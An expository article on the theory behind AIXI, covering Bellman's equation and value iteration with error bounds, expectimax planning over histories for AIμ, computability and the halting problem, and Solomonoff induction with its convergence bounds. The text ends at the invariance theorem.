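# AIXI as Bellman Planning over a Solomonoff Prior, and Why It Cannot Be Computed

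## Bellman's equation and why small tables make it computable

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent that acts as well as possible in an environment it does not know. Marcus Hutter proposed it in 2000. The name is AI followed by the Greek letter ξ (xi). *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes it as a combination of two older theories. Sequential decision theory gives the best course of action when the probabilities of every outcome are known. Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, from the 1960s, predicts data from an unknown source, assuming only that some computer program could generate the source's probabilities. AIXI uses Solomonoff's predictions in place of the true probabilities that decision theory requires.

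AIXI is defined exactly, but no program can compute what it would do, as Hutter acknowledges in his abstract. Its central equation comes from dynamic programming, a method that the American mathematician Richard Bellman developed at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s. By contrast, for a small problem with known rules, a person with a pocket calculator can solve Bellman's equation to any desired accuracy and prove that they have done so. That proof rests on a few conditions, most of which AIXI does not satisfy.

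### Agent, environment and reward

At each step, an agent chooses an action, and its environment then returns a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The history is the full record of actions and percepts so far, and a policy is a rule that gives the next action for every history. Without the reward, the agent and environment would be symmetrical, since both turn inputs into outputs. Hutter breaks the symmetry for the practical reason that people will eventually be the agent's environment, and they want to decide what counts as good.

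The agent's task is to collect as much reward as it can. Over an unlimited future, the total may be infinite, and we cannot rank policies by comparing infinite totals. One remedy is to give the agent a fixed lifetime. Another is discounting, which multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of the same reward now, and an agent that receives the maximum reward of 1 at every step collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. In general, no policy can collect a discounted total above 1/(1 − γ). A policy's value is its expected sum of future rewards, either discounted or up to the end of the lifetime.

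Bellman's method applies most simply to a Markov decision process. In the usual definition, given in Jamieson's lecture course at the University of Washington, this consists of a finite set of states, a set of actions, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, a discount factor, a distribution for the first state, and a transition rule P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that the next percept depends only on the last percept and the action, not on the rest of the history (Leike, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, 2016). In this setting percepts are usually called states, and a policy need only assign one action to each.

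### The Bellman equation

*The Theory of Dynamic Programming* (Bellman, 1954) starts with the obvious way to find the best policy, which is to list every possible sequence of decisions, compute the return of each, and keep the best. Ten choices at each of ten stages give ten billion sequences, and Bellman considered the method virtually impossible when chance plays a part. It also produces a great deal of unnecessary information, because someone who can tell what to do next in any state doesn't need a list of all the decisions that will follow.

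This led Bellman to the principle of optimality. Whatever the first state and the first decision were, the remaining decisions must form an optimal policy for the state that resulted. So the choice now reduces to a comparison between actions, where each action scores its immediate reward plus the value of wherever it leads. Write V(s) for the best achievable value from state s. Then

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) ],

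where the sum runs over all states s′. This is the Bellman equation, and there is one such line for every state.

Three years later Bellman (1957), in *A Markovian Decision Process*, studied the same recursion without a discount, over N stages. The motivating case was a factory machine with several possible sources of failure. Its state lists how many items it has made since each source was last examined. At every stage the owner can carry on, inspect, or replace a part, and each decision has a cost and changes the odds of a breakdown. Bellman proved that if every action has at least some fixed positive probability of leading from any state to any other, the best total return grows in proportion to N, at a rate that does not depend on the starting state.

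The trouble with the equation is that V stands on both sides. Now and then a formula gets around this. Bellman's example has two gold mines and one delicate digging machine, which at each use either extracts a fixed share of a mine's gold or breaks for good. The best rule is to dig wherever the expected immediate gain is larger relative to the expected immediate loss. But Karlin and Shapiro found that this rule fails in more complicated problems, and Bellman judged such equations to be, in the main, "analytically intransigent". The way out was successive approximation. Start with any guess, put it into the right-hand side, take the result as the next guess, and repeat:

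Vₙ₊₁(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · Vₙ(s′) ].

This is value iteration, and one pass through all the states is called a sweep. For a known, finite problem, value iteration needs only a table with one number per state, hence the name tabular dynamic programming.

### Two states, worked through

A simple example has two states, A and B, a discount factor of 0.9, and no randomness. In A the agent can stay, for a reward of 0.5, or move to B, for a reward of 0. In B it can only stay, for a reward of 1.

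The solution is easy to find by hand. Staying in B forever is worth 10, so V(B) = 10. From A, moving to B is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, while staying in A forever is worth only 5, so V(A) = 9. This value satisfies the Bellman equation, because staying in A for one more step and then acting optimally would give only 0.5 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.6. Value iteration instead starts with both values at zero, and its first three sweeps are as follows.

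| Sweep | A, if it stays | A, if it moves | Best action in A | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | stay | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.9 | stay | 0.95 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 1.355 | 1.71 | move | 1.71 | 2.71 |

The best action in A changes at the third sweep. When the table starts at zero, the numbers after n sweeps are the best returns available to an agent with n steps left. With two steps left, going to B gives up half a point now and earns a full point one step later, which discounting cuts to 0.9, just short of the 0.95 from staying put. With three steps left, going to B earns more than staying. The best action doesn't change after that, but the numbers keep climbing for a long time. After ten sweeps they are still only about 5.5 for A and 6.5 for B.

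### How the program bounds its own error

Knowing that the guesses converge is not very useful without knowing how far off the table is when we stop after twenty or two hundred sweeps.

Suppose we run one sweep on each of two tables of values, and let d be the largest difference between the tables in any state. For a given state and action, the reward is the same in both calculations, so the two scores differ by γ times an average of the differences between the tables. That average is at most d, so the scores differ by at most γd. If every action's score shifts by at most γd, the highest score does too. One sweep therefore shrinks the largest difference between any two tables to at most γ times its previous size, which makes the sweep a contraction.

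Now let one of the two tables be the true V. A sweep leaves it unchanged, because it satisfies the Bellman equation. The distance between the true table and the current guess therefore shrinks by a factor of γ each time. True values lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so a table of zeros starts out wrong by at most that much, and

error after n sweeps ≤ γⁿ / (1 − γ).

In the example, the error after n sweeps is at most 10 × 0.9ⁿ. This bound is 0.0106 after 65 sweeps and 0.0096 after 66, so 66 sweeps guarantee an error below 0.01. From the third sweep on, both entries are below their true values by exactly this bound. The contraction also means that the equation has only one solution, because a sweep would bring two different solutions closer together, yet it must leave every solution unchanged. *Markov Decision Problems*, a textbook chapter, uses contracting mappings to show that some optimal policy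 is stationary, meaning that it depends on the current state but not on the time step.

There is also a rule for deciding when to stop that looks only at the last two tables. Let c be the largest change that the latest sweep made to any entry, and e the unknown error of the new table. The old table was within c of the new one, so its error was at most e + c. The sweep cut that error by a factor of γ or better, which gives e ≤ γ(e + c), and rearranging,

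e ≤ γc / (1 − γ).

*Bounding Fixed Points of Set-Based Bellman Operator and Nash Equilibria* (2020) gives the textbook form of the rule, which is that the table is within ε/2 of the true values once c is smaller than ε(1 − γ)/(2γ). The rule uses ε/2 because a similar argument shows that the policy which takes the best-looking action according to the final table has a value within ε/2 of that table, so the policy falls short of the optimum by less than ε. For a table accurate to within 0.01 in the example, the program stops when no entry has changed by more than about 0.0011, which happens at sweep 66, as the advance calculation predicted.

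The program already has every number in that inequality, so it can certify its result without knowing the true values. It can also certify the choice of action. From the fourth sweep on, the scores for moving and staying in A differ by 0.4. By sweep 38 the possible errors in the two scores add up to less than 0.4, which proves that moving is best, 35 sweeps after the program first scored moving higher.

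At γ = 0.9, halving the error takes only about seven more sweeps, whatever the current error. Tseng (1990), in *Solving H-horizon stationary Markov decision problems in time proportional to log H*, describes an approximation algorithm for problems with H stages whose running time grows only with the logarithms of H and 1/ε and with 1/(1 − γ). The 1/(1 − γ) term adds the most computation when γ is close to 1. For the same accuracy of 0.01, the bound is 917 sweeps at γ = 0.99, compared with 66 at γ = 0.9, because the agent has to look much further ahead.

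### What the guarantee rests on

The program must have the dynamics. The transition probabilities and rewards appear in every line of the calculation, and someone has to write them in beforehand. Leike draws the line between planning and reinforcement learning here: a planner receives the true environment and only has to find a good policy with limited computation, whereas a learner must discover the environment by acting in it, which Leike calls fundamentally more difficult. (Bellman worked on problems with unknown dynamics too.)

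There must also be finitely many states, since a sweep visits all of them and would otherwise never end. The agent must also be able to observe which state it is in. If the agent in the example could not tell A from B, it would not know which row to read, even with a correct table. It would have to infer its state from the history, for instance from a run of rewards of 0.5, and planning over histories takes a different and much larger calculation.

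The discount also matters, because the proof depends on the factor γ. Other objectives, such as maximizing the probability of reaching a particular state, need other stopping rules. Even with a discount, a stricter rule can require an extra condition on γ, as in *Value iteration with stopping criterion* (2026), where the tolerance shrinks exponentially from sweep to sweep.

A problem can meet all these conditions and still be infeasible in practice, because when several variables describe the state, the table needs a row for every combination of their values. Bellman called this difficulty "the curse of dimensionality" in the preface to a 1956 technical report, which Ellis quotes in *The Curse of Dimensionality* (2024). Bellman and Dreyfus (1959), in *Functional Approximations and Dynamic Programming*, calculated the table size for 100 possible values per variable. One variable takes 100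 entries, two take 10,000, three take a million and five take ten billion. On the computers of the day, a problem with one variable was easy, one with two was feasible, and one with three exceeded the fast memory. The factory machine with five sources of failure, and a count of up to a hundred for each, would be out of reach.

To avoid storing the table, they represented the value function as a weighted sum of standard polynomials and kept only the weights, which for five variables meant 3,003 numbers instead of ten billion. In a one-variable test the results agreed well with the full table, giving 8.666 against 8.67 at one end of the range and 1.782 against 1.77 at the other. But the test does not bound the error in general. A polynomial may fit the true function badly, and the contraction argument for the table does not cover the error this adds at each step. Leike, who gives the example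 of a video game screen with millions of pixels, notes that in 2016 there was still no known guarantee of convergence for nonlinear approximations of the value function.

In general, no deterministic algorithm can escape the curse of dimensionality and keep a worst-case guarantee. Rust, Traub and Wozniakowski report a 1989 proof by Chow and Tsitsiklis that, for a sufficiently broad class of problems with continuous states, the minimum computation needed to approximate the solution to Bellman's equation in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of variables.

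### Turing machines and the halting problem

A table with ten billion rows would take a lot of computation, but the calculation would end, and the stopping rule would still hold. Incomputability is a different kind of obstacle, and defining it requires a precise definition of a program. The standard definition comes from the British mathematician Alan Turing, who in 1936 broke down the work of a person calculating on paper into the smallest possible steps.

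A Turing machine has a tape of squares, as long as it needs, with at most one symbol in each square, and a head that sits over one square at a time. It also has a finite number of internal conditions and a finite list of rules. For example, a rule might say that if the machine is in condition 3 and the head is over a 1, it writes a 0, moves one square left, and goes to condition 5. The machine starts with the input on the tape and follows its rules until it reaches a condition that tells it to halt. Whatever is then on the tape is the output. Some machines never reach such a condition and run forever. Nobody has found a step-by-step procedure that a Turing machine could not carry out, given enough time, and value iteration is certainly one it could perform.

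Turing also showed that a single machine can simulate any other Turing machine. A universal Turing machine reads a coded description of another machine, called a program, followed by that machine's input, and then does whatever the other machine would have done. An ordinary computer is a universal machine, apart from its limited memory. There are many universal machines, much as there are many programming languages, and a task with a short program on one may need a long program on another.

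Hutter models the agent's policy and the environment as two Turing machines that interact in a loop. The agent writes its actions on a tape that the environment reads, and the environment writes percepts on a second tape that the agent reads. Each machine also has a private work tape. If the environment is a known machine, and the actions, percepts and lifetime are all finite, there are only finitely many policies, and a program can find the best one by trying them all. Hutter calls the assumption of a completely known environment unrealistic and says that it has "trivialized everything".

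A function is computable if some Turing machine, given any input, halts with the correct output. A real number can have infinitely many decimals, so when the output is real, the machine also receives a tolerance ε and must halt with a fraction within ε of the true value. Value iteration with its stopping rule meets this definition because its input is a finite table of fractions and a tolerance, and the program can calculate in advance how many sweeps it needs to reach that tolerance, so it always halts.

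Some clearly defined functions are not computable. The best-known comes from the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will ever halt on a given input. Suppose a program H could always decide this. Then one could write another program, D, that takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program halts when given its own text as input. D runs for ever if H outputs "halts", and halts if H outputs "runs for ever". When D is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of H's output, so H is wrong about D. Hence no program can decide the halting problem for every program and input.

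If a program halts, running it for long enough will show that it does. This gives a sequence of guesses, like the sweeps of value iteration. The true value is 1 if the program halts and 0 if it does not, and the guess starts at 0 and changes to 1 if the program stops. For every program, the guesses eventually reach the right value and stay there. But if a program is still running after a million steps, the guess of 0 may be exactly right or off by 1. No general method can give these guesses an error bound that shrinks to zero, as the stopping rule does for value iteration, because such a method would solve the halting problem.

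## Planning over whole histories in a known environment

Value iteration works from a finite list of states, and the agent must be able to tell which state it is in. Hutter's first step towards AIXI drops both requirements and assumes only that the agent has the environment's true probabilities. The best agent under this assumption is AIμ, where μ (mu) stands for the known environment. Aslanides calls it the informed agent in *AIXIjs*, a website that demonstrates such agents. Usually nobody knows the true environment, so AIμ mainly serves as a theoretical upper bound on how well any agent could do, as Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues note in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* (2017).

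### The history as the state

Outside Markov decision processes, the last percept may leave out something that affects what happens next. A card player who remembers only the latest card will do worse than one who remembers the whole game. The complete history always suffices, and Leike notes that in the general setting no simpler summary does.

So let μ(e | h, a) be the probability of percept e after history h and action a. The one restriction is that a percept cannot depend on actions the agent has yet to take. Write hae for the history h followed by action a and percept e, and V(h) for the best expected sum of rewards from h to the end of the agent's lifetime. At the end of the lifetime V is 0. Before that, Bellman's argument applies as it did to states:

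V(h) = max over a of Σ μ(e | h, a) · [ r + V(hae) ],

where the sum runs over all percepts e, and r is the reward in e. AIμ takes an action that attains the maximum.

Hutter starts from a different definition and proves that it leads to the same actions. In his definition, the environment is one of many deterministic machines, μ gives each machine a weight, and the agent compares entire policies by their weighted average reward. The probability of a sequence of percepts is the total weight of the machines that would produce it in response to the agent's actions. The calculation is therefore the same whether the world is random or the agent merely lacks information about a deterministic world.

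### Unfolding the recursion

V stands on both sides of the equation again, but now we can get rid of it by substitution, because every history on the right is one step longer than the one on the left. For a lifetime of two steps, substituting once gives

V = max over a₁ Σ over e₁ μ(e₁ | a₁) · [ r₁ + max over a₂ Σ over e₂ μ(e₂ | a₁e₁a₂) · r₂ ].

The first reward can move inside the inner sum, since the agent already has it when choosing a₂, and the probabilities of the second percept add up to one. The first probability can move inside as well, because multiplying the score of every action by the same number does not change which is best. The product of the two probabilities is the probability of both percepts together, so

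V = max over a₁ Σ over e₁ max over a₂ Σ over e₂ (r₁ + r₂) · μ(e₁e₂ | a₁a₂).

A lifetime of m steps gives m such pairs of a maximum and a sum, and this calculation is called expectimax. It resembles minimax, the classic method for games like chess, which is based on the assumption that the program will choose its best move and the opponent will choose the reply worst for the program. Expectimax replaces the opponent's worst reply with an average over what the environment may do.

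### Two levers, two steps

Suppose an agent has a lifetime of two steps and pulls one of two levers at each step. Each pull gives a reward of 1 or 0, which is the whole percept. The left lever gives 1 with probability 0.5 on every pull. The right lever either always gives 1 or always gives 0, and the probability that it always gives 1 is 0.4. The agent knows these probabilities but not which kind of right lever it has.

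With two actions and two possible payments at each of two steps, the tree has 4 × 4 = 16 leaves. We work backwards from the last step, as in value iteration, but the table has a row for each history instead of each state.

| First pull and payment | Chance of that payment | Left next is worth | Right next is worth | Value of the history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Left, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
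| Right, 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Right, 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Pulling left first is worth 0.5 × (1 + 0.5) + 0.5 × (0 + 0.5) = 1.0. Pulling right first is worth 0.4 × (1 + 1) + 0.6 × (0 + 0.5) = 1.1. So AIμ pulls the right lever first, even though that pull gives less reward on average, because the result reveals which kind of lever the right one is. AIμ needs no separate rule for exploring, because the tree includes the later choices that make this information valuable.

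The percepts in this example do not form a Markov decision process. After a payment of 1, the right lever pays with probability 0.4 if the payment came from the left lever, and with certainty if it came from the right one. A table with one row per percept would put both cases in the same row.

The maxima and sums must also alternate in the order in which the pulls and payments happen, which gives the correct value of 1.1. If we put both maxima first, the agent has to fix both pulls in advance. Its best plan is then to pull left twice, for 1.0, because its second pull can't respond to the first payment. If we put both sums first, the agent sees what kind of lever it faces before it acts, and it expects 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.4.

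### Histories in Bellman's equation

Hutter's earlier paper *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence* maps the recursion over histories onto Bellman's equation. Complete histories are the states, the conditional probabilities μ(e | h, a) form the transition matrix, and the values of histories form the value function. Every environment then satisfies the Markov property, since the current state contains the entire past.

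AIμ therefore does not need the usual assumptions that its environment is Markov, stationary and fully observable. Percepts may depend on something that happened a thousand steps ago. The environment's rules can change over time, because the length of the history gives the time step and μ can assign different probabilities at step 5 and step 500. Relevant facts can also be hidden from the agent, as the type of the right lever is.

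But this is Bellman's equation mostly in form. In *Universal Sequential Decisions in Unknown Environments*, Hutter calls the reduction artificial and prefers the unfolded expression to the "pseudorecursive" form. The recursion is useful for a Markov decision process because the agent returns to the same states and can reuse the values it has calculated for them. A history grows by one action and one percept at every step, so each history occurs at most once in the agent's lifetime.

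Hutter also expects individual percepts to recur very rarely. He imagines an agent with a video camera for input and a screen for output, which lives for about four billion steps and whose action and percept at each step together take about 65,000 bits. The number of possible action-percept pairs then has almost 20,000 digits, so the agent could never try them all or count on seeing one of them again.

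### Why a table saves nothing

No two branches of the tree meet, so a table would need a separate row for every node. In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009) report that the computation needed for direct calculation grows as the product of the numbers of actions and percepts, raised to the power of the number of steps (the horizon). They call this "unacceptable for all but tiny values" of the horizon.

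With 2 actions and 4 percepts, each step multiplies the number of branches by 8. Ten steps give 8¹⁰ leaves, or about 1.07 billion, and twenty give about 1.15 × 10¹⁸. Bellman's principle of optimality still saves a lot of work, because the agent can work backwards through the tree and settle each decision separately. A ten-step policy must specify an action after every possible sequence of up to nine percepts, which makes 349,525 decisions, so an agent that compared whole policies would have 2 to the power of 349,525 of them to try.

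Planning may be much simpler in a particular environment. However long the agent in the example lives, it only needs to remember whether it has tried the right-hand lever and, if so, whether it paid. With a lifetime of 1,000 steps, a table with three rows (untried, pays, doesn't pay) would replace a tree with 4¹⁰⁰⁰ leaves. Similarly, Leike notes that most Atari games become Markov decision processes once the agent treats the last four video frames as one percept. Hutter discusses environments that consist of independent episodes, such as a series of chess games. The agent can ignore earlier episodes, and if episodes have a maximum length, looking further ahead than that never changes its action.

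These shortcuts all depend on knowing something about the environment's structure. Two histories are interchangeable if they lead to the same probabilities for everything that follows, and Hutter sees no obvious rule for identifying such pairs in every environment. His definition has to cover all environments, so it uses the full history.

### The effective horizon

With discounting the agent has no last step, so the tree never ends and there are no leaves to work backwards from. The remedy is to cut it. It helps to multiply every value by 1 − γ, which puts it between 0 and 1. The recursion then becomes

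V(h) = max over a of Σ μ(e | h, a) · [ (1 − γ) · r + γ · V(hae) ].

Rewards more than n steps away can add at most γⁿ to this value. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) defines the effective horizon for a tolerance η as the smallest number of steps after which all remaining reward is worth at most η. With geometric discounting, this is the smallest n for which γⁿ ≤ η. A tree of depth n gives the same result as n sweeps of value iteration starting from zero, so the error bound for the table also applies to the tree.

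The effective horizon stays constant under geometric discounting but grows in proportion to the agent's age under power discounting, which weights the reward at time t by t^(−β). For β = 2 and a tolerance of 0.05, Leike's formula gives a horizon of about 19 times the current time step, so an agent at step 100 would have to look about 1,900 steps ahead.

Some discount functions cause a more basic problem. The recursion assumes that the agent's later choices will agree with its present plan, and this holds only if the relative weight of any two future rewards stays the same as time passes. Lamont and colleagues ran an approximate AIμ in a small deterministic world with two actions. One action paid 4 points at once, and the other paid 1,000 points, but only after six uses in a row. The program looked ten steps ahead by Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures instead of listing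 them all. (This world has only 1,024 ten-step plans, so listing them would have been easy. They used the sampling method because it was their platform's default.)

With geometric discounting, the agent took the small reward at every step for γ up to 0.4 and collected 792 points in 200 steps. From γ = 0.6 upwards, it collected the maximum of 33,000. At γ = 0.5 it wavered between the two, probably because of sampling errors. Hyperbolic discounting divides a reward d steps away by 1 + κd for some constant κ. At κ = 1.8, the agent planned at every step to take the small reward now and start on the large one immediately afterwards, so it never started on the large one in all 200 steps.

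### What a program can guarantee

*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that a program can compute an ε-optimal policy for any known computable environment if the discount function is also computable. An ε-optimal policy is one whose value after every history is within ε of the best achievable. The proof assumes finitely many actions and percepts, rewards between 0 and 1, and probabilities for the next percept that always sum to one.

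The proof cuts the tree at the effective horizon for ε/2. The remaining tree is finite, and the program can calculate everything in it to any required accuracy. Once the program has estimated the value of every action to within ε/2, the action with the highest estimate is at most ε worse than the best action.

The losses from cutting the tree do not add up over time if the agent makes a fresh plan for the next n steps each time it acts. After each step, the other n − 1 steps of the old plan are still available, and since rewards are never negative, extending that plan by another step cannot make it worse. The agent can therefore expect at least as much reward as its n-step plan would bring, which is within γⁿ of the optimum. Rounding errors can add up, but the program can calculate with enough digits to keep their total below any chosen limit.

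Leike and Hutter prove only that the exactly optimal policy is limit computable, meaning that a program can output guesses that eventually settle on the right action, but it may never be able to determine that they have settled. The difficulty arises when two actions have equal value. Suppose a program calculates both values to more and more decimal places. If they differ, the difference will eventually show up. If they are equal, either action is optimal, but the program can never rule out a difference at a later decimal place. The lever example avoids this problem because its lifetime is finite and its probabilities are simple fractions, which a program can compare exactly. Accepting a loss of up to ε avoids it in general, since the program can then stop as soon as any remaining difference is too small to matter.

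So AIμ keeps the most important property of tabular dynamic programming, a program that halts with a guaranteed error, without requiring a small set of states. But the program can require an impractical amount of computation. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, it cuts off the tree at the first step where 0.9ⁿ falls below 0.05, which is step 29. With 2 actions and 4 percepts, the tree has 8²⁹ leaves, or about 1.5 × 10²⁶. A computer that evaluated a billion leaves per second would take almost five billion years to choose the first action. With 8 percepts instead of 4, the tree would be more than 500 million times larger.

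## The Solomonoff prior over all computable environments

AIμ needs the true probabilities of its environment, which an agent in an unfamiliar world does not have. The agent with the two levers handled a small version of this problem by averaging over the two possible kinds of right lever. Solomonoff's theory of induction averages over every possibility that a computer program can simulate. The theory is simpler without actions, so we start with predicting the next symbol in a sequence.

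### Two coins

Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, considers a coin that lands heads with a probability of either 1/3 or 2/3. Nothing favours either value, so each candidate starts with a prior weight of 1/2. After each toss, Bayes' rule multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability that candidate gave to the result, then rescales the weights to add up to one. The prediction for the next toss is the average of the two candidates' predictions under these posterior weights.

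| Tosses so far | Weight of the 2/3 coin | Weight of the 1/3 coin | Probability of heads next |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.5 |
| Heads | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0.556 |
| Heads, heads | 4/5 | 1/5 | 0.6 |
| Heads, heads, heads | 8/9 | 1/9 | 0.630 |
| Heads, heads, heads, tails | 4/5 | 1/5 | 0.6 |

Each head doubles the odds on the 2/3 coin and each tail halves them. When heads lead tails by ten, the odds are 1,024 to 1 and the predicted probability of heads is 0.666.

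We can get the same predictions without updating any weights. Let B(x) be the weighted average of the probabilities that the candidates give to a whole string x:

B(x) = Σ w(ν) · ν(x),

where ν (nu) runs over the candidates and w(ν) is the prior weight of each. This is a Bayesian mixture. The probability that the symbol a follows x is B(xa)/B(x). Two heads in a row have probability ½ × 4/9 + ½ × 1/9 = 5/18, and three have probability ½ × 8/27 + ½ × 1/27 = 1/6. Dividing 1/6 by 5/18 gives 0.6, as in the table.

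Bayes' rule does not supply the candidates or the prior weights. If the coin really lands heads nine times in ten, the mixture will settle on the 2/3 coin and never give heads a probability above 2/3.

### A list of every program

Solomonoff's remedy was to put every computable source of data on the list and give more weight to those with short descriptions. Hutter connects this with Occam's razor, which favours simple explanations, and Epicurus' advice to keep every explanation that fits the observations. Solomonoff published several versions of the idea in 1964, but not in a fully rigorous form. According to *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026), Leonid Levin, a student of Andrei Kolmogorov, made the framework precise in the early 1970s.

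The measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity. The complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program p that makes a chosen universal Turing machine U print x:

K(x) = min { length of p : U(p) = x }.

No program may be the beginning of another, so that the machine can tell where each one ends.

A string of a million ones has low complexity, because a program that prints it needs little more than the number one million and an instruction to repeat. A program can always contain a full copy of the string, so K(x) is never more than the length of x, plus twice the logarithm of that length, plus a constant. Most strings have no description much shorter than the string itself. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a complexity below n − 10. The complexity of a probability distribution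 is the length of the shortest program that computes it.

For prediction we need a machine that reads its program one bit at a time and writes its output one bit at a time, never erasing anything. Suppose that fair coin flips supply the program. A given program of ℓ bits then comes up with probability 2^(−ℓ). The Solomonoff prior M(x) is the probability that the output begins with x:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), over all minimal programs p whose output begins with x.

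A program is minimal if it no longer produces all of x when we remove its last bit. Without this condition, the sum would count the same coin flips many times, because the machine still prints x when we add more bits to the end of the program.

M is also a Bayesian mixture. Since every program for a universal machine starts with a code for some other machine, Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, group the programs in the sum by these codes. Random bits begin with the code for machine i with probability 2^(−length of the code), and the bits after that are random input for machine i. Therefore

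M(x) = Σ w(i) · νᵢ(x), with w(i) = 2^(−length of the code for i),

where νᵢ(x) is the probability that machine i prints x on random input. They also prove the converse. Take any mixture of all these νᵢ with positive weights that add up to at most one. If a program can approach the weights from below, the mixture is the Solomonoff prior of some universal machine.

A toy machine with only four codes illustrates both forms. It is not universal, because a universal machine has a code for every machine. The last three columns give each code's contribution to M.

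| Code | What the machine does | Weight | M(0) | M(00) | M(000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Copies the rest of its input | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 |
| 10 | Prints 0 forever | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 110 | Prints 010101… forever | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| 111 | Prints 00, then nothing more | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 |
| Total | | 1 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 5/16 |

The copying machine contributes 1/8 to M(00), whether M is written as a sum over programs or as a mixture. In the sum, the contribution comes from the single program 000, the code 0 followed by the two bits to copy, which three coin flips produce with probability 1/8. In the mixture, it is the machine's weight of 1/2 times the probability of 1/4 that two random bits are both 0.

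After the output 00, the probability of another 0 is M(000)/M(00) = 5/8, and the probability of a 1 is 1/8. The remaining 1/4 is the probability that the machine running is the one that stops after 00. After ten zeros, the probability of an eleventh is 1025/1026.

### Dominance and the bound on total error

No term in the mixture is negative, so if we drop all of them but one, the sum can only get smaller. Hence for every string x and every candidate ν,

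M(x) ≥ w(ν) · ν(x).

This property is called dominance. Hutter (2005), in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence*, gives the constant w(ν) as 2^(−K(ν)). Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, expresses dominance as an upper bound on logarithmic loss. A predictor's loss on each symbol is log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability it gave that symbol. On a string of zeros, a machine that prints only zeros has no loss. M has some, but its total never exceeds the length of that machine's code, however long the string becomes.

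The bound on total error follows in a few lines. Suppose that the true sequence is computable, by a program of k bits. By dominance, M gives every initial stretch of it a probability of at least 2^(−k). Let p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on be the probabilities that M gives to the correct symbol at each step. Their product is the probability that M gives to the whole stretch, so it never falls below 2^(−k). The error at step t is 1 − pₜ, which is never more than ln(1/pₜ). Adding up the steps gives

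Σ (1 − pₜ) ≤ Σ ln(1/pₜ) = ln( 1/(p₁p₂p₃…) ) ≤ k ln 2.

For an infinite sequence with a 100-bit program, the errors add up to at most 69.3. The toy machine's code for printing zeros has two bits, so the bound for a sequence of zeros is 1.39. The actual errors are 0.25, 0.33, 0.375, 0.1, 0.056 and so on, and they add up to about 1.17.

When the source μ is random, even a perfect predictor cannot know the next symbol, so we compare M's probabilities with those of μ. By dominance, μ(x)/M(x) is at most 2^K(μ) for every x, so the expected logarithm of this ratio is at most K(μ) ln 2. The logarithm splits into one term per step. For binary sequences, the expected term at each step is at least twice the squared difference between the probabilities that M and μ give to the next symbol. This leads to the result that Solomonoff proved in 1978:

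expected total of squared differences ≤ ½ ln 2 · K(μ), up to a constant.

If μ has a complexity of 100 bits, the expected total squared error of M's predictions is at most 34.7. Each step where M's probability is wrong by more than 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to the total, so the expected number of such steps is at most about 3,470. These steps can occur at any time.

Hutter extends the bound to decisions. Suppose each prediction leads to a loss between 0 and 1, and a predictor who knows μ expects a total loss of L. A predictor who uses M instead expects an extra loss of at most 2K(μ) ln 2 + 2√(L · K(μ) ln 2). If K(μ) is 100 bits and L is one million, the extra loss is less than 16,800, or about 1.7 percent of L. Hutter concludes that, computation aside, the problem of sequence prediction "has been solved in a universal way".

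These guarantees hold for the exact M. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, prove that the error of a predictor only slightly different from M can grow exponentially with K(μ). Sterkenburg doubts that the guarantees justify Occam's razor. The derivation works for any prior that gives the true source positive weight, so dominance alone accounts for the convergence, and the preference for short programs affects only the size of the bound.

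The convergence theorem covers a set of sequences with total probability one, so M may fail to converge on some individual sequences. These exceptions can include sequences that are typical of μ. The usual definition of "typical" is Martin-Löf randomness, which requires that M(x) exceed μ(x) by at most a constant factor across all prefixes x of the sequence. *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Loef Random Sequences* (2007) gives a version of M, a computable μ and a typical sequence on which the predictions do not converge. *Predictions and algorithmic statistics for infinite sequences* (2020) proposes predicting instead with the single computable distribution that best explains the data so far. The squared errors of this predictor have a finite sum on every typical sequence.

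### Changing the universal machine

All these bounds depend on the choice of universal machine, because the lengths of programs do. Let U and V be two universal machines. U can run any program written for V if it first reads a code for V, and this code has some fixed length c. Therefore

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c for every string x,

and the same holds with the two machines exchanged, with a different constant. This is the invariance theorem. If c is 1,000 bits, switching from V to U raises the bound on the total squared error by at most 347, whatever the source is.

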